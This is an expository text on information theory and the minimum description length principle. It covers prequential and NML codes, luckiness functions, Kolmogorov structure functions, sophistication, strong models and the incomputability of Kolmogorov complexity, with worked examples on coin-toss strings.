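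A prequential code predicts each item from the items before it, and pays $-\log_2 p$ bits for an outcome to which it gave probability $p$. For a coin, the simplest method would be to predict with the frequency of 1s so far. This fails on the four-to-one string, which begins 00011: after three 0s the method gives a 1 no chance at all, and the next digit then costs infinitely many bits. The remedy is to add half an imaginary 0 and half an imaginary 1 to the counts, so that after $m$ digits with $m_1$ 1s the predicted probability of a 1 is

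$$\frac{m_1 + \tfrac12}{m+1}.$$

The first five digits now take 1, 0.42, 0.26, 3 and 1.74 bits. For coins, this code is exactly the mixture code with Jeffreys' prior. Adding one 0 and one 1 to the counts, as Laplace proposed, gives the mixture code with a uniform prior. For most other model classes, mixture and prequential codes can behave similarly but aren't identical.

The total code length of the predictions again has two parts. The first is the length we would have needed if we had known the best fixed bias from the start. The second is the extra length needed to learn the bias, which corresponds to the complexity. For the code with half counts, this extra length is typically about 3.6 bits after 100 tosses and 7.0 bits after 10,000, so more than half of it comes from the first hundredth of the data.

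Here is the regret, in bits, of four codes on strings of 10,000 digits. The two-part code gives codewords of equal length to the 101 coins with $\theta = 0, 0.01, 0.02, \ldots, 1$.

| Code | 2,000 1s | 50 1s | No 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, in hundredths | 6.7 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
| Mixture, uniform prior | 6.6 | 9.1 | 13.3 |
| Mixture, Jeffreys' prior | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| NML | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

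On the string with 2,000 1s, two of the simpler codes beat NML slightly. The even grid does badly on the string with 50 1s, because the nearest usable coin has twice the right bias, and in that region the two are easy to tell apart using the data. The uniform prior does worst on the string of all 0s.

Grünwald and Roos point out that prequential codes can be used without knowing the sample size in advance, whereas NML requires it because its sum runs over all data sets of that size. Prequential codes are also often easier to compute, which is one reason researchers use them to measure the description length of neural networks. They resemble cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back during fitting, except that they predict every item exactly once and never use later items to predict earlier ones. Their guarantees are weaker than those of the other codes, because the known proofs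 that the regret stays near $\frac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ mostly assume that some hypothesis in the class produced the data.

### Equal numbers of parameters, unequal complexity

The integral in the formula for the complexity can differ greatly between classes with the same number of parameters. Grünwald gives an example from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli. Two models describe how the perceived intensity $y$ of a stimulus, such as the brightness of a light, depends on its physical intensity $x$:

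- Stevens' model: $y = ax^b + Z$
- Fechner's model: $y = a\ln(x+b) + Z$

In both models, $a$ and $b$ are adjustable and $Z$ is normally distributed noise. In 2000, Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's model and fitted both models to each sample. Stevens' model fitted 67% of the samples better than the model that had generated them.

The reason is that Stevens' model can produce a greater variety of curves. With positive $a$, Fechner's curve always flattens out as $x$ increases, while Stevens' can flatten, stay straight or get steeper, depending on whether $b$ is below, equal to or above 1. It can therefore follow more of the accidental patterns that noise produces in four points. Grünwald puts the difference in this part of the complexity at 3.8, even with Stevens' $b$ limited to values below 3. When both models fit equally well, refined MDL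 selects Fechner's. In *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, Myung, Pitt and colleagues explain such choices geometrically. They treat the integral as the volume of a model class in a space where the distance between two hypotheses reflects how easily data can distinguish them.

The example also shows why MDL is not the same as the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits for every parameter, whatever the model class. Both classes in the example have two parameters, so their BIC penalties are equal. BIC would therefore have selected whichever model fit better, and been wrong 67% of the time. Some textbooks still treat the two methods as equivalent, partly because Rissanen's early work used the name "MDL criterion" for the formula that his first two-part code shares with BIC, and the name stuck.

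BIC also goes wrong when the number of parameters is not small compared with the sample. A Markov chain of order 13 has 8,192 parameters, so BIC's penalty for a string of 10,000 digits is about 54,000 bits. The parametric complexity can't be more than 10,000 bits, because there are only $2^{10{,}000}$ such strings and none has a maximum likelihood above 1. Each parameter therefore adds at most 1.2 bits on average, compared with 6.6 under BIC. The approximation with the integral doesn't help here, since it also requires $k$ to be much smaller than $n$. For the repeating string, the correction doesn't change the choice of order 3 over higher orders. Order 3 already fits perfectly, and a higher order can't have a lower complexity because its class includes every chain of order 3.

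### Infinite complexity and luckiness

NML works for any class when there are finitely many possible data sets, but it is often undefined when the data are unbounded. Suppose measurements follow a normal distribution with a known spread $\sigma$ and an unknown mean. However far the data lie from 0, some mean fits them as well as the mean 0 fits data around 0. The line contains infinitely many distinguishable means, so the sum of maximum likelihoods is infinite and dividing by it cannot produce a probability distribution.

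If we know that the average of the data lies between $-K$ and $K$, the complexity is finite again:

$$\log_2 K + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi} - \log_2\sigma + 1.$$

With 100 measurements and $\sigma = 1$, the complexity is 6.3 bits for $K = 10$ and 13.0 bits for $K = 1{,}000$. It now depends on the boundary $K$, and there may be no good reason to choose one value over another. Rissanen addressed this in 1996 by stating $K$ first, in a short code for whole numbers, and then using NML within that range. This adds only a few bits, but it brings back a two-part code and slightly favors means near zero.

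The more general repair is a luckiness function $v(\theta)$, which assigns a non-negative weight to each hypothesis. One multiplies the likelihood by this weight before maximizing and normalizing:

$$P_v(x) = \frac{\max_\theta P(x\mid\theta)\,v(\theta)}{\int \max_\theta P(y\mid\theta)\,v(\theta)\,dy}.$$

We can use any $v$ that makes the integral finite. If the data favor a hypothesis with a large weight, we are lucky and the code is short even for a small sample. Otherwise we need more data before the code compresses well.

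According to Grünwald and Roos, a luckiness function expresses a hope rather than a belief, although it looks like a Bayesian prior. They discuss predicting one quantity from $m$ others, only some of which may be useful. One can encode a selection by stating how many quantities it contains, and then which ones. With $m = 100$, it takes 19 bits to select 2 quantities and 76 to select 20. Someone who is fairly sure that all 100 have some influence may still use this code, because a few of them alone might predict reasonably well. A Bayesian who gives a small selection a high prior considers it likely to be true, or at least acts as if it were.

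The user still has to pick $v$. Grünwald and Roos recommend a constant $v$ whenever that gives a finite complexity. Otherwise, the user can often set aside the first few observations and use their likelihood as the luckiness function for the rest. They also show that a two-part code is, to a close approximation, the special case in which $v$ is a prior over a grid of hypotheses and $L(H) = -\log_2 v(H)$. So in the classes where NML fails, choosing $v$ is still partly arbitrary, as choosing $L(H)$ was, but the choice is now an explicit preference that users can examine and defend.

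This preference matters more when there are more parameters than observations. *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) studies linear regression with $n$ observations and $d$ coefficients. When $d > n$, some choice of coefficients typically fits any set of responses perfectly, and the NML complexity is infinite. Limiting the range of the responses makes the complexity finite, but it then measures only the size of that range. A luckiness function solves this, but the complexity then depends on the function chosen.

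Dwivedi and colleagues therefore consider a family of luckiness functions based on ridge regression, a method that penalizes large coefficients. They define the complexity as the smallest expected number of excess bits that any code in the family achieves. With random, normally distributed predictors, the complexity grows in proportion to $d$ as long as $d < n$, but only like $\log d$ beyond that. A model with far more coefficients than data points can thus be much simpler than its parameter count suggests. They measure the excess against a true distribution that is assumed to have produced the data, which is the kind of assumption Rissanen wanted to avoid.

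### Naming the regularity

An NML message doesn't encode a value of $\theta$, but it still has to identify the model class if there are infinitely many to choose from. Otherwise we could put every Markov chain with rational parameters in its own class. Each class would have a complexity of zero, and we would always choose a chain that gives the data probability 1. Refined MDL is therefore a hybrid that specifies the class in the first part of the message and encodes the data with a universal code in the second. As in the two-part code, the designer has to choose a code for the classes, and no code can give infinitely many classes codewords of the same length.

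For the repeating string, such a description shows that a Markov chain of order 3 suits the digits, but not which one. The parameters distinguish a chain that repeats 0001 from one that repeats 0111, and the code doesn't specify them. The amount of structure doesn't depend on the string either. Under the class of biased coins, it is 7.0 bits for both the four-to-one string and the coin-toss string. These omissions matter a good deal for saying what the regularity is, but hardly matter for predicting the next digit or choosing a class, apart from some cases in which universal codes lead to bad choices.

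A mixture of coins is not itself a coin. Grünwald describes a more awkward case from biology, where researchers want to reconstruct how a group of species descended from common ancestors. They need a single family tree, because a weighted average of several quite different trees is almost impossible to interpret. Wallace's minimum message length always provides a single tree because it always uses two-part codes.

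Users of refined MDL can recover a hypothesis by taking the best-fitting member of the chosen class, or the one that maximizes $P(x\mid\theta)\,v(\theta)$. Grünwald and Roos see no conceptual or mathematical need for two-part codes here, because these estimates converge on the truth under the same conditions as two-part estimates. But these estimates have unlimited digits, and a two-part code also determines how many digits are worth stating.

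Encoding the hypotheses need not take many bits. For 10,000 coin tosses, a good grid has about 157 possible biases, spaced more closely near 0 and 1. Its worst-case regret is about 8 bits, one more than for the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code. Grünwald notes that with many parameters the difference between the best two-part codes and NML shrinks toward zero. He adds that in practice people often use much cruder two-part codes, whose worst-case regret is far larger.

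## Can structure be separated from noise in a single string if any program may serve as the hypothesis?

The codes described so far depend on a model class chosen beforehand, so the same digits can count as noise under biased coins and as structure under Markov chains. In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed admitting every hypothesis that a program can write out, with a description length equal to the length of its shortest program. He left only a short abstract on the idea, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi later worked out much of the theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) survey the resulting field in *Algorithmic statistics*.

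In Kolmogorov's proposal, a hypothesis about a string $x$ is a finite set $S$ of strings that includes $x$. The description begins with the shortest program that lists the members of $S$, and then gives the position of $x$ in that list. Its length is

$$K(S) + \log_2|S|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of members. The earlier description of the four-to-one string, by its position among all strings with the same number of 1s, was of this kind.

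Using sets instead of probability distributions usually makes little difference. If a distribution $P$ gives $x$ a probability of $2^{-k}$, the code for $P$ describes $x$ in $k$ bits. At most $2^k$ strings can have a probability that high, so the position of $x$ in a list of them also takes at most $k$ bits. A program can produce the list from $P$ and $k$.

These results hold only up to a constant multiple of $\log_2 n$ bits for strings of length $n$. This allowance covers things like stating lengths and marking where one part of a message ends. For 10,000 digits, $\log_2 n$ is about 13. The figures below omit these terms.

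The program for $S$ has to print the complete list and then stop. If programs could instead keep adding members without ever indicating that the list was complete, one very short program could run all programs of up to $k$ bits side by side and print whatever they produce. Its list would contain every string of complexity $k$ or less, about $2^k$ strings, so it would describe any string of complexity $k$ in about $k$ bits. Every string would then have an optimal hypothesis with almost no content, and all of the string's information would count as noise.

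### The structure function

Two hypotheses are available for any string of length $n$. The set of all $n$-digit strings costs almost nothing to state, but it leaves $n$ bits for the position. The set that contains only $x$ leaves nothing for the position, but it costs $K(x)$ bits. The structure function gives the best result available at each price in between:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

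We take the smallest set containing $x$ that a program of at most $\alpha$ bits can list, and count the bits needed to specify the position of $x$ in that set.

The sufficiency line is the straight line $K(x) - \alpha$. The curve of $h_x$ cannot go below it, because no two-part description is shorter than $K(x)$. The curve must also fall by at least one bit for every bit added to $\alpha$ until it reaches 0, because we can cut any list into $2^s$ equal parts and use $s$ more bits to specify which part contains $x$.

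A set on the sufficiency line is a sufficient statistic, which means that the two-part description using it is as short as any description of $x$. The simplest such set, found where the curve first meets the line, is the minimal sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat its complexity as the amount of meaningful information in $x$ and the remaining bits as noise. Beyond the point where the curve meets the line, each bit added to the hypothesis makes the set smaller only by recording a bit of noise, as the unneeded decimals of a coin's bias did.

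Kolmogorov used the curve to distinguish two senses of "random". A string is random in a negative sense if it has no short definition. It is also random in a positive sense only if its curve reaches the line at some small $\alpha$ and then follows it down, which means the string is an ordinary member of some simple set.

If the coin-toss string has no shorter description, adding 10,000 zeros to the end gives a 20,000-digit string with a complexity of about 10,000 bits. Locating this string in the set of all 20,000-digit strings takes 20,000 bits. The set of strings whose second half is all zeros takes hardly any more bits to describe, and locating the string in it takes only 10,000. The curve therefore reaches the sufficiency line while the set's description is still very short. The structure is the second half of zeros, and the noise is the 10,000 tosses.

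### Fit and length

A set can be a poor hypothesis because $x$ is an unusual member of it. Let $K(x\mid S)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it receives the list $S$ as input. This is at most $\log_2|S|$, since the program can use the position of $x$, and the randomness deficiency is the amount by which it falls short:

$$d(x\mid S) = \log_2|S| - K(x\mid S).$$

By a counting argument, fewer than one member in $2^c$ has a deficiency of more than $c$ bits. The repeating string has a deficiency of about 8,100 bits in the set of 10,000-digit strings with 2,500 1s, because a few words are enough to single it out. When the deficiency is close to 0, no simple property distinguishes $x$ from most other members. Vereshchagin and Vitányi relate this to lossy compression, using the example of sending a picture of rain over a poor connection. The sender can transmit the information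 that the picture shows rain and let the receiver choose the drops at random.

The optimality deficiency is the number of bits by which the two-part description exceeds the shortest description of any kind:

$$\delta(x, S) = K(S) + \log_2|S| - K(x).$$

Here is how five hypotheses do on the coin-toss string followed by 10,000 zeros:

| Hypothesis | $K(S)$ | $\log_2\lvert S\rvert$ | Total | Randomness deficiency | Optimality deficiency |
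|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000-digit strings | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Second half all 0s | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the first 4,000 digits also fixed | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| The string alone | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half all 0s, one unrelated string removed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The last row adapts an example of Vereshchagin and Shen's. We take the set of strings whose second half is blank and remove one string, whose first half is another 10,000 random digits unrelated to ours. Our string is as ordinary in the reduced set as in the full one, so the fit is still perfect. But a program that lists the reduced set has to specify which string to leave out, which takes 10,000 bits, so the description is 10,000 bits too long.

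In general, the optimality deficiency exceeds the randomness deficiency by $K(S\mid x)$, the number of bits in the hypothesis that we cannot get from the data.

### Why the shortest description fits best

MDL minimizes length, although what we want from a hypothesis is fit. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that minimizing length also gives the best fit. Suppose we consider only sets with $K(S) \le \alpha$. Any of these that minimizes $K(S) + \log_2|S|$ also has, up to a logarithmic term, the smallest randomness deficiency that any of them can achieve. This deficiency is

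$$h_x(\alpha) + \alpha - K(x),$$

the height of the curve above the sufficiency line.

This is not obvious when $\alpha$ is too small for a sufficient statistic, because all the available hypotheses then fit badly and one might expect a longer description to fit better than the shortest one. The proof shows that whenever a set contains $k$ bits that are absent from the data, a simpler set can replace it.

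Suppose $S$ is such a set. Then $x$ must belong to at least about $2^k$ sets as simple and as small as $S$. If there were fewer, we could list those sets and identify $S$ by its number in the list, using fewer than $k$ bits. We go through all sets of this complexity and size, counting how many times each string has appeared. Whenever a string not yet in a batch reaches a count of $2^k$, we set aside a new batch of all strings with at least half that count. No string outside the batch can reach $2^k until another $2^{k-1}$ sets have been counted, so there are few batches, and stating the number of a batch takes about $k$ bits fewer than stating $S$. The simpler hypothesis is the batch that contains $x$ or, if that batch is larger than $S$ and has to be cut into pieces, the piece that contains $x$.

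In the table, $k$ is 10,000. We could have removed any of about $2^{10{,}000}$ strings, and nearly all of them would have had the same effect on the fit. The set with nothing removed is 10,000 bits simpler.

This theorem holds for every individual string, whatever produced it, whereas statistical guarantees are usually probabilistic and assume that the data come from a source in the model class. The theorem also helps in comparing rival explanations, because people who each propose a program and a set can compare the total lengths of their descriptions, even though nobody can compute how well a set fits a string. The converse is false, because a set can fit perfectly and still give a long description, as the last row of the table shows.

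Vereshchagin and Vitányi also link the curve to prediction. We can use a set $S$ containing $x$ as a prequential code by taking the members that agree with all the digits so far and using the proportion that continue with a 1 as the probability that the next digit is 1. The total log loss on $x$ is then exactly $\log_2|S|$ bits. Conversely, any predictor defines the set of strings on which its total loss is no greater than its loss on $x$. So $h_x(\alpha)$ is also, up to a logarithmic term, the lowest total loss that a predictor of complexity $\alpha$ or less can achieve on $x$.

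### Sophistication and the possible curves

In 1988 Moshe Koppel proposed a version in which the hypothesis is a program $P$ that produces $x$ from an input $D$. $P$ must be total, meaning it halts on every input. The sophistication of $x$ is the length of the shortest such $P$ for which $P$ and $D$ together take at most $K(x) + c$ bits, where $c$ is a small allowance. If $P$ did not have to be total, it could always be the universal computer, with the shortest program for $x$ as its input, and no string would have more than a constant amount of structure. *Meaningful Information* identifies sophistication with the minimal sufficient statistic for total functions, and the results for finite sets carry over to it with logarithmic error. Effective complexity, a measure from physics, is closely related.

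Nearly every curve that obeys the constraints above is the structure function of some string. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that if a curve starts at $n$ or below, falls by at least one bit for every bit of $\alpha$, and reaches 0 at $\alpha = k$, then some string of length $n$ and complexity about $k$ follows it, with an error of around $\log_2 n$ plus the number of bits needed to describe the curve. We can find this string by listing all the sets that would put their members below the curve. The condition on the slope keeps these sets from covering all strings of length $n$, so we take the first string left uncovered.

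A curve may have several steep drops, where a slightly more complex hypothesis explains much more. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, propose a series of such drops as a definition of emergence, the appearance of new properties in systems with many parts.

Antistochastic strings are at one extreme. Take one with 10,000 digits and a complexity of 4,000 bits. Its curve starts at 10,000 and falls as slowly as the rules allow, so that at $\alpha = 3{,}900$ the smallest set still has $2^{6{,}100}$ members. At about $\alpha = 4{,}000$ the curve drops straight to 0. Before the drop, no hypothesis does better than one that fixes some of the digits and leaves the rest open, so all 4,000 bits count as structure. If we keep any 4,000 digits and erase the rest, a program with only a few extra bits of information can restore the whole string.

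Many strings can share a curve. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) uses counts by Vereshchagin and Shen to argue that structure is rare, but that strings with the same structural profile are plentiful and differ only in their noise. In our example, we could replace the first half with almost any other 10,000 digits without changing the curve.

Sophistication can be very sensitive to the allowance $c$, because some curves stay just above the sufficiency line over a wide range of $\alpha$. If a curve stays 200 bits above the line until $\alpha$ reaches 3,000, the sophistication is about 3,000 for $c = 150$ and close to 0 for $c = 250$. *m-sophistication* (2010) gives this instability as the reason for coarse sophistication, a variant that adds $c$ to the result instead of fixing $c$ in advance.

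### Strings that chance does not produce

A string is $(\alpha, \beta)$-stochastic if it belongs to some set of complexity at most $\alpha$ in which its randomness deficiency is at most $\beta$. Informally, a stochastic string is a typical member of a simple set. Non-stochastic strings of length $n$ exist for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to a little less than $n$. However, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, nobody can identify a specific string with high sophistication.

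Sampling from a simple distribution $P$ almost never produces a non-stochastic string, because the chance of a randomness deficiency above $c$ bits is at most $2^{-c}$, so $P$ is almost certainly a good hypothesis for the sample. Running a simple total program on the sample almost never produces one either, since the same program turns a good hypothesis about its input into a good hypothesis about its output. But a program that halts on only some inputs can turn a stochastic string into a non-stochastic one. The universal computer does this when it runs the shortest program for a non-stochastic string, because the shortest program for any string is incompressible and therefore stochastic.

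Leonid Levin explained why even programs of this kind almost never produce a non-stochastic string by chance. Suppose we run all programs in parallel and list each string of complexity up to $k$ as it appears. The complete list contains $N_k$ strings, where $N_k$ is roughly $2^k$. Anyone who knows $N_k$ can tell when the list is finished, and can then work out which programs of up to about $k$ bits will ever halt.

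Suppose $x$ has complexity $k$. If much of the list comes after $x$, then $x$ lies in a large block that takes few bits to specify, so $x$ is stochastic. If only about $2^{k-s}$ strings come after $x$, we can wait until $x$ appears and learn $N_k$ to within $2^{k-s}$, which amounts to knowing its first $s$ binary digits. A string whose simplest good hypothesis has complexity $s$ therefore contains about $s$ bits of information about which programs halt.

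Random processes are very unlikely to produce that much information about anything fixed in advance. For any string $u$, the probability that a program running on coin tosses prints something with $d$ bits of information about $u$ is at most about $2^{-d}$. So the probability of an $n$-digit output with no good hypothesis of complexity $\alpha$ or less is at most $2^{-\alpha}$ times some power of $n$. Vereshchagin and Shen regard it as a philosophical question whether non-stochastic strings appear in the real world.

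The argument assumes strings of a known length. Vovk (2026), in *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects*, drops that assumption and finds that the result then depends on whether the hypotheses are finite sets or probability distributions. With finite sets, the probability that a random program produces a non-stochastic object falls more slowly, as $\alpha$ grows, than any computable function that tends to 0. This is because if $x$ is a typical member of a simple set, the number $K(x)$ must be easy to describe, and for many outputs it is not. With distributions, the probability again falls almost as fast as $2^{-\alpha}$.

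### Standard descriptions

The blocks in Levin's argument create a difficulty for the whole approach. Their sizes are the powers of two in the binary expansion of the number of strings in the list. For a list of 13 strings, 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, so the first block contains the first 8 strings, the second the next 4, and the third the last one. Each block is a standard description of the strings in it.

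To print a block of $2^j$ strings from the list of all strings of complexity up to $m$, a program needs only the first $m-j$ binary digits of the number of strings in the list. The block therefore has complexity $m-j$, and specifying the position of $x$ within it takes another $j$ bits, for a total of $m$ bits. When $m = K(x)$, no description of $x$ is shorter.

Vereshchagin and Shen show that for every set containing $x$, there is a standard description of $x$ whose complexity and total code length are no greater than the set's, up to logarithmic terms. This holds even for the minimal sufficient statistic. But a standard description of complexity $i$ contains the same information as the number $N_i$, so it depends on $x$ only through $i$.

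One example is an old recording, digitized with its dust and scratches. We might hope that its minimal sufficient statistic would describe the original sound and the general character of the scratches, leaving the exact scratches as noise. But another hypothesis of the same size and complexity contains only information about which programs halt. The corresponding standard description of an unrelated recording with the same amount of structure would contain the same information.

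If the curve falls steeply just before it meets the sufficiency line, all the minimal sufficient statistics contain the same information, in the sense that a short program can turn any of them into any other. The best explanations of the data therefore agree. But one of them is a standard description, so the others contain the same information about halting.

Levin reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, since any string with a lot of structure in this sense must contain a lot of information about halting. The structure a listener cares about may not count at all. If someone composed the recorded tune by throwing dice, the set of all recordings of all such tunes would be a far simpler hypothesis and would give an equally short description, so the notes would count as noise along with the scratches.

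### Strong models

One proposed repair is a stricter test of when a string contains the information in a hypothesis. A short program can turn $x$ into its standard description by generating the list until $x$ appears and then completing the block, but the same program never halts on a string too complex to be in the list. Nikolai Vereshchagin therefore proposed admitting only total programs, which halt on every input. The total conditional complexity $CT(S\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest total program that turns $x$ into $S$, and $S$ is a strong model for $x$ if $CT(S\mid x)$ is small.

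The stricter definition also deals with a puzzle that Osamu Watanabe raised. If we replace a string with its shortest program, the structure seems to vanish, because the program is incompressible and its curve follows the sufficiency line almost from the start. The string and the program contain nearly the same information under the ordinary definition, but not necessarily under the stricter one, because in general no short total program turns the shortest program back into the string.

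A strong model is essentially one class in a simple classification of all strings. A total program assigns a set to every string, and we can group the strings that receive the same set. Classifying strings by their number of 1s, or by their first half, produces strong models.

*Orbits as Strong Models* (Banerjee, 2026) studies classifications based on symmetry, where two strings belong to the same class if some transformation from a chosen group turns one into the other. If the group contains every reordering of the digits, this classifies strings by their number of 1s, which suits the four-to-one string. Banerjee also shows that any collection of symmetries small enough to search will miss some simple structure. A failed search is evidence that the string has little symmetry, but the string may still be far from random.

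Alexey Milovanov proved a theorem that supports the restriction to strong models. It concerns strings made of an antistochastic string $y$, with length $2k$ and complexity $k$, followed by $2k$ random digits. The natural hypothesis is the set of all strings of the same length that begin with $y$. The set has complexity $k$, and specifying a string's position in it takes $2k$ bits, so the total is $3k$, which is as short as possible. The set is also a strong model, because a short total program can keep the first half of any string and list all the ways to continue it. Milovanov showed that no standard description with nearly the same complexity and size is strong, because any total program that produces one from the string must be at least some fixed fraction of $k$ bits long.

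The proof starts by showing that if such a block were strong, a short total program could find its first member from $y$ alone. If such a program existed, we could run it on all $2^{2k}$ strings as long as $y$ and get a finite collection of strings, one of which is in the block. Once all of them have appeared in the list, only about $2^{2k}$ strings remain, and we can state their exact number in about $2k$ bits. We could then compute the total number of strings in the list from the short program and these $2k$ bits. But that total has about $3k$ binary digits and is incompressible, so no such program exists.

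Restricting hypotheses to strong models fails for some strings. Vereshchagin and Shen call a string normal if strong models do about as well as unrestricted hypotheses at every level of complexity, and strange if they do not. Every permitted curve has normal strings that match it at least approximately, and all antistochastic strings are normal.

Strange strings also exist. A theorem of Vereshchagin's implies, for instance, that some strings with 9,000 digits and a complexity of 6,000 have a sufficient statistic of complexity 3,000 with $2^{3{,}000}$ members. Even if we accept total programs of nearly 3,000 bits, the smallest strong model of that complexity has about $2^{6{,}000}$ members, so its two-part description is 3,000 bits too long. A strong model gives a shortest description only when its complexity is near 6,000, and such a model includes all the noise.

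Strange strings are rare among all strings of a given length, but there are sets in which at least 99% of the members are strange. In this example, such a set would have a complexity of about 3,000 bits. Since its strange members are also non-stochastic, Levin's argument implies that a random process is very unlikely to produce one unless it already has the information needed to describe the set.

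In *Two Problems for Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015) describe two fundamental problems that make many existing proposals for measuring sophistication unsound. They suggest that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively.

### Structure in a whole and its parts

Researchers still build on the division into structure and noise. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, use it to say when a whole has structure that its parts lack. Suppose a string $x$ consists of two parts, $x_a$ and $x_b$. Let $m_x$, $m_a$ and $m_b$ be the simplest hypotheses that give the shortest two-part descriptions of the whole and of each part. The amount of novel compositional structure is then

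$$K(m_x\mid m_a, m_b),$$

the number of bits it takes to state the hypothesis for the whole given those for the parts.

They explain the idea with computer code, where the hypothesis corresponds to a library of reusable functions. If a long block of code occurs once in each half of a program, making it a library function doesn't shorten either half on its own, but it does shorten the whole program, so the library for the whole contains a function that neither half's library has. Two unrelated programs placed side by side score close to zero because their joint library is the two separate libraries combined. The score is also close to zero if the second half only reuses the first half's library.

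The definition assumes that each string has one simplest hypothesis. When any program may serve as the hypothesis, a standard description always ties with the natural one up to logarithmic terms, which Elmoznino and colleagues also ignore. On a literal reading, the measure might therefore compare only how much information the parts and the whole contain about halting programs. In their experiments, they used computable approximations, which exclude standard descriptions. They chose a profile of compositional structure and searched for strings and images that matched it, finding strings with nested patterns and images that resemble abstract art.

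## What follows if the shortest description cannot be computed?

The theory of single strings measures everything against $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. We can't find $K(x)$ just by running every program up to slightly longer than $x$ and picking the shortest one that prints $x$, because some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all in advance. For example, a short program could look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and print $x$ if it finds one. To know whether this program is a description of $x$, we would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

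Every other method fails too. The proof resembles Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words". If there is such a number, the phrase in quotation marks has just described it in eleven. Grünwald and Vitányi turn the paradox into a proof along these lines:

1. Suppose that some program computes $K(x)$ for every string $x$.
2. We build it into a second program, which goes through all strings from the shortest up, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first one with a complexity of at least $m$. There always is one, because there are only finitely many programs shorter than $m$ bits.
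3. The second program consists of a fixed part of $c$ bits and the number $m$, which takes about $2\log_2 m$ bits to state.
4. Since it prints a string with a complexity of at least $m$, it must itself be at least $m$ bits long. So $m \le c + 2\log_2 m$.
5. This is false for large $m$. If $c$ is 10,000 and $m$ is a million, a program of about 10,041 bits prints a string that no program under a million bits can print. The program we assumed in step 1 therefore cannot exist.

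In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) gives a stronger version. No algorithm can give the right value for infinitely many strings and no answer for the rest, because the second program could then search only the strings that get an answer. (A table can still store the right values for finitely many strings.) At every length $n$, there are also strings whose complexity takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to state even when the string is given, or about 13 bits for 10,000 digits. Stating an arbitrary number up to $n$ takes about as many bits, so having the string is almost no help in these cases.

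### Presence and absence of regularity

We can still approach $K(x)$ from above by running all the candidate programs in parallel, one step at a time, and keeping track of the shortest one that has printed $x$ so far. Its length never increases and eventually reaches $K(x)$, but we can't tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running might yet print $x$. However long we decide to wait, the estimate will still be too high for infinitely many strings.

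Because the shortest description cannot be computed, evidence about regularity is one-sided. Anyone who claims that a string has a regularity can produce a short program, and others can run it and check. Nothing comparable can show that a string has no regularity. If an algorithm could approach $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program for $x$, from below, we could run it alongside the one that approaches from above until the two estimates met. That would compute $K(x)$, which is impossible.

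Berry's argument also applies to a program that computes only a lower bound on $K(x)$, even one that may be far too low. Such a program can therefore never report a value much greater than its own length.

If we know that a string records fair coin tosses, the counting argument makes it almost certain that the string is incompressible, though it doesn't prove it. Without an assumption about the source, we can't use the argument to judge whether the string is one of the few that are compressible.

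Vitányi reports that an algorithm can narrow the candidates for any string of length $n$ to a list of around $n^2$ programs, at least one of which prints the string and is within a constant number of bits of the shortest program that does. But we can't always tell which one it is, because some shorter programs on the list may run forever.

### Chaitin's incompleteness theorem

Mathematical proof can't establish the absence of regularity either. By Chaitin's theorem, every formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that proves only true statements has a constant $L$ such that the system never proves $K(x) > L$ for any particular string $x$.

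To see why, suppose a program lists all the proofs in the system until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above $L$, and then prints that string. The program needs only the rules of the system, the number $L$ and a fixed search routine. If $L$ is greater than the total length of these, the program would print a string that no program so short can print. So no such proof exists. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states that a true theory cannot prove that a string is more complex than the theory itself, up to a constant.

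According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. Suppose it is 3,000. At most one in $2^{7000}$ 10,000-digit strings has a complexity of 3,000 or less. The system can prove that nearly all 10,000-digit strings are above this limit, but it can't prove this for any particular string. We could add an axiom that a particular string has a complexity above 5,000, but we would have no proof that the axiom was true. The theory would also become more complex, because its axioms would now contain the string.

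The same limit applies to sophistication, the length of the structural part of a string's description. A string's sophistication can't exceed its complexity by more than a constant, so a proof that sophistication is well above $L$ would also prove that $K(x)$ is above $L$. The system therefore can't prove that any particular string has sophistication well above $L$.

### Approaching the best hypothesis

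A search for the best two-part code works much like the search for $K(x)$. Vereshchagin and Vitányi run all programs of up to $\alpha$ bits in parallel. Whenever a program $p$ prints a finite set $S$ containing $x$, they compute $|p| + \log_2|S|$ and keep the set if this total is the shortest so far. There are finitely many such programs, so the search eventually settles on a set. By their theorem about the shortest two-part code, this set fits the string about as well as any set of its complexity can. Again, nothing shows when the search has settled.

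The smallest randomness deficiency available at complexity $\alpha$ measures how well the best set fits, and it is harder to approximate. It equals the height of the string's curve above the sufficiency line. Our estimates of both the curve and the line fall as the computation continues, so the gap between them can widen or narrow. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that no algorithm can approach this number with estimates that only rise or only fall. If the estimates only rise, the algorithm cannot even guarantee that they will end up within a third of the string's length of the true value.

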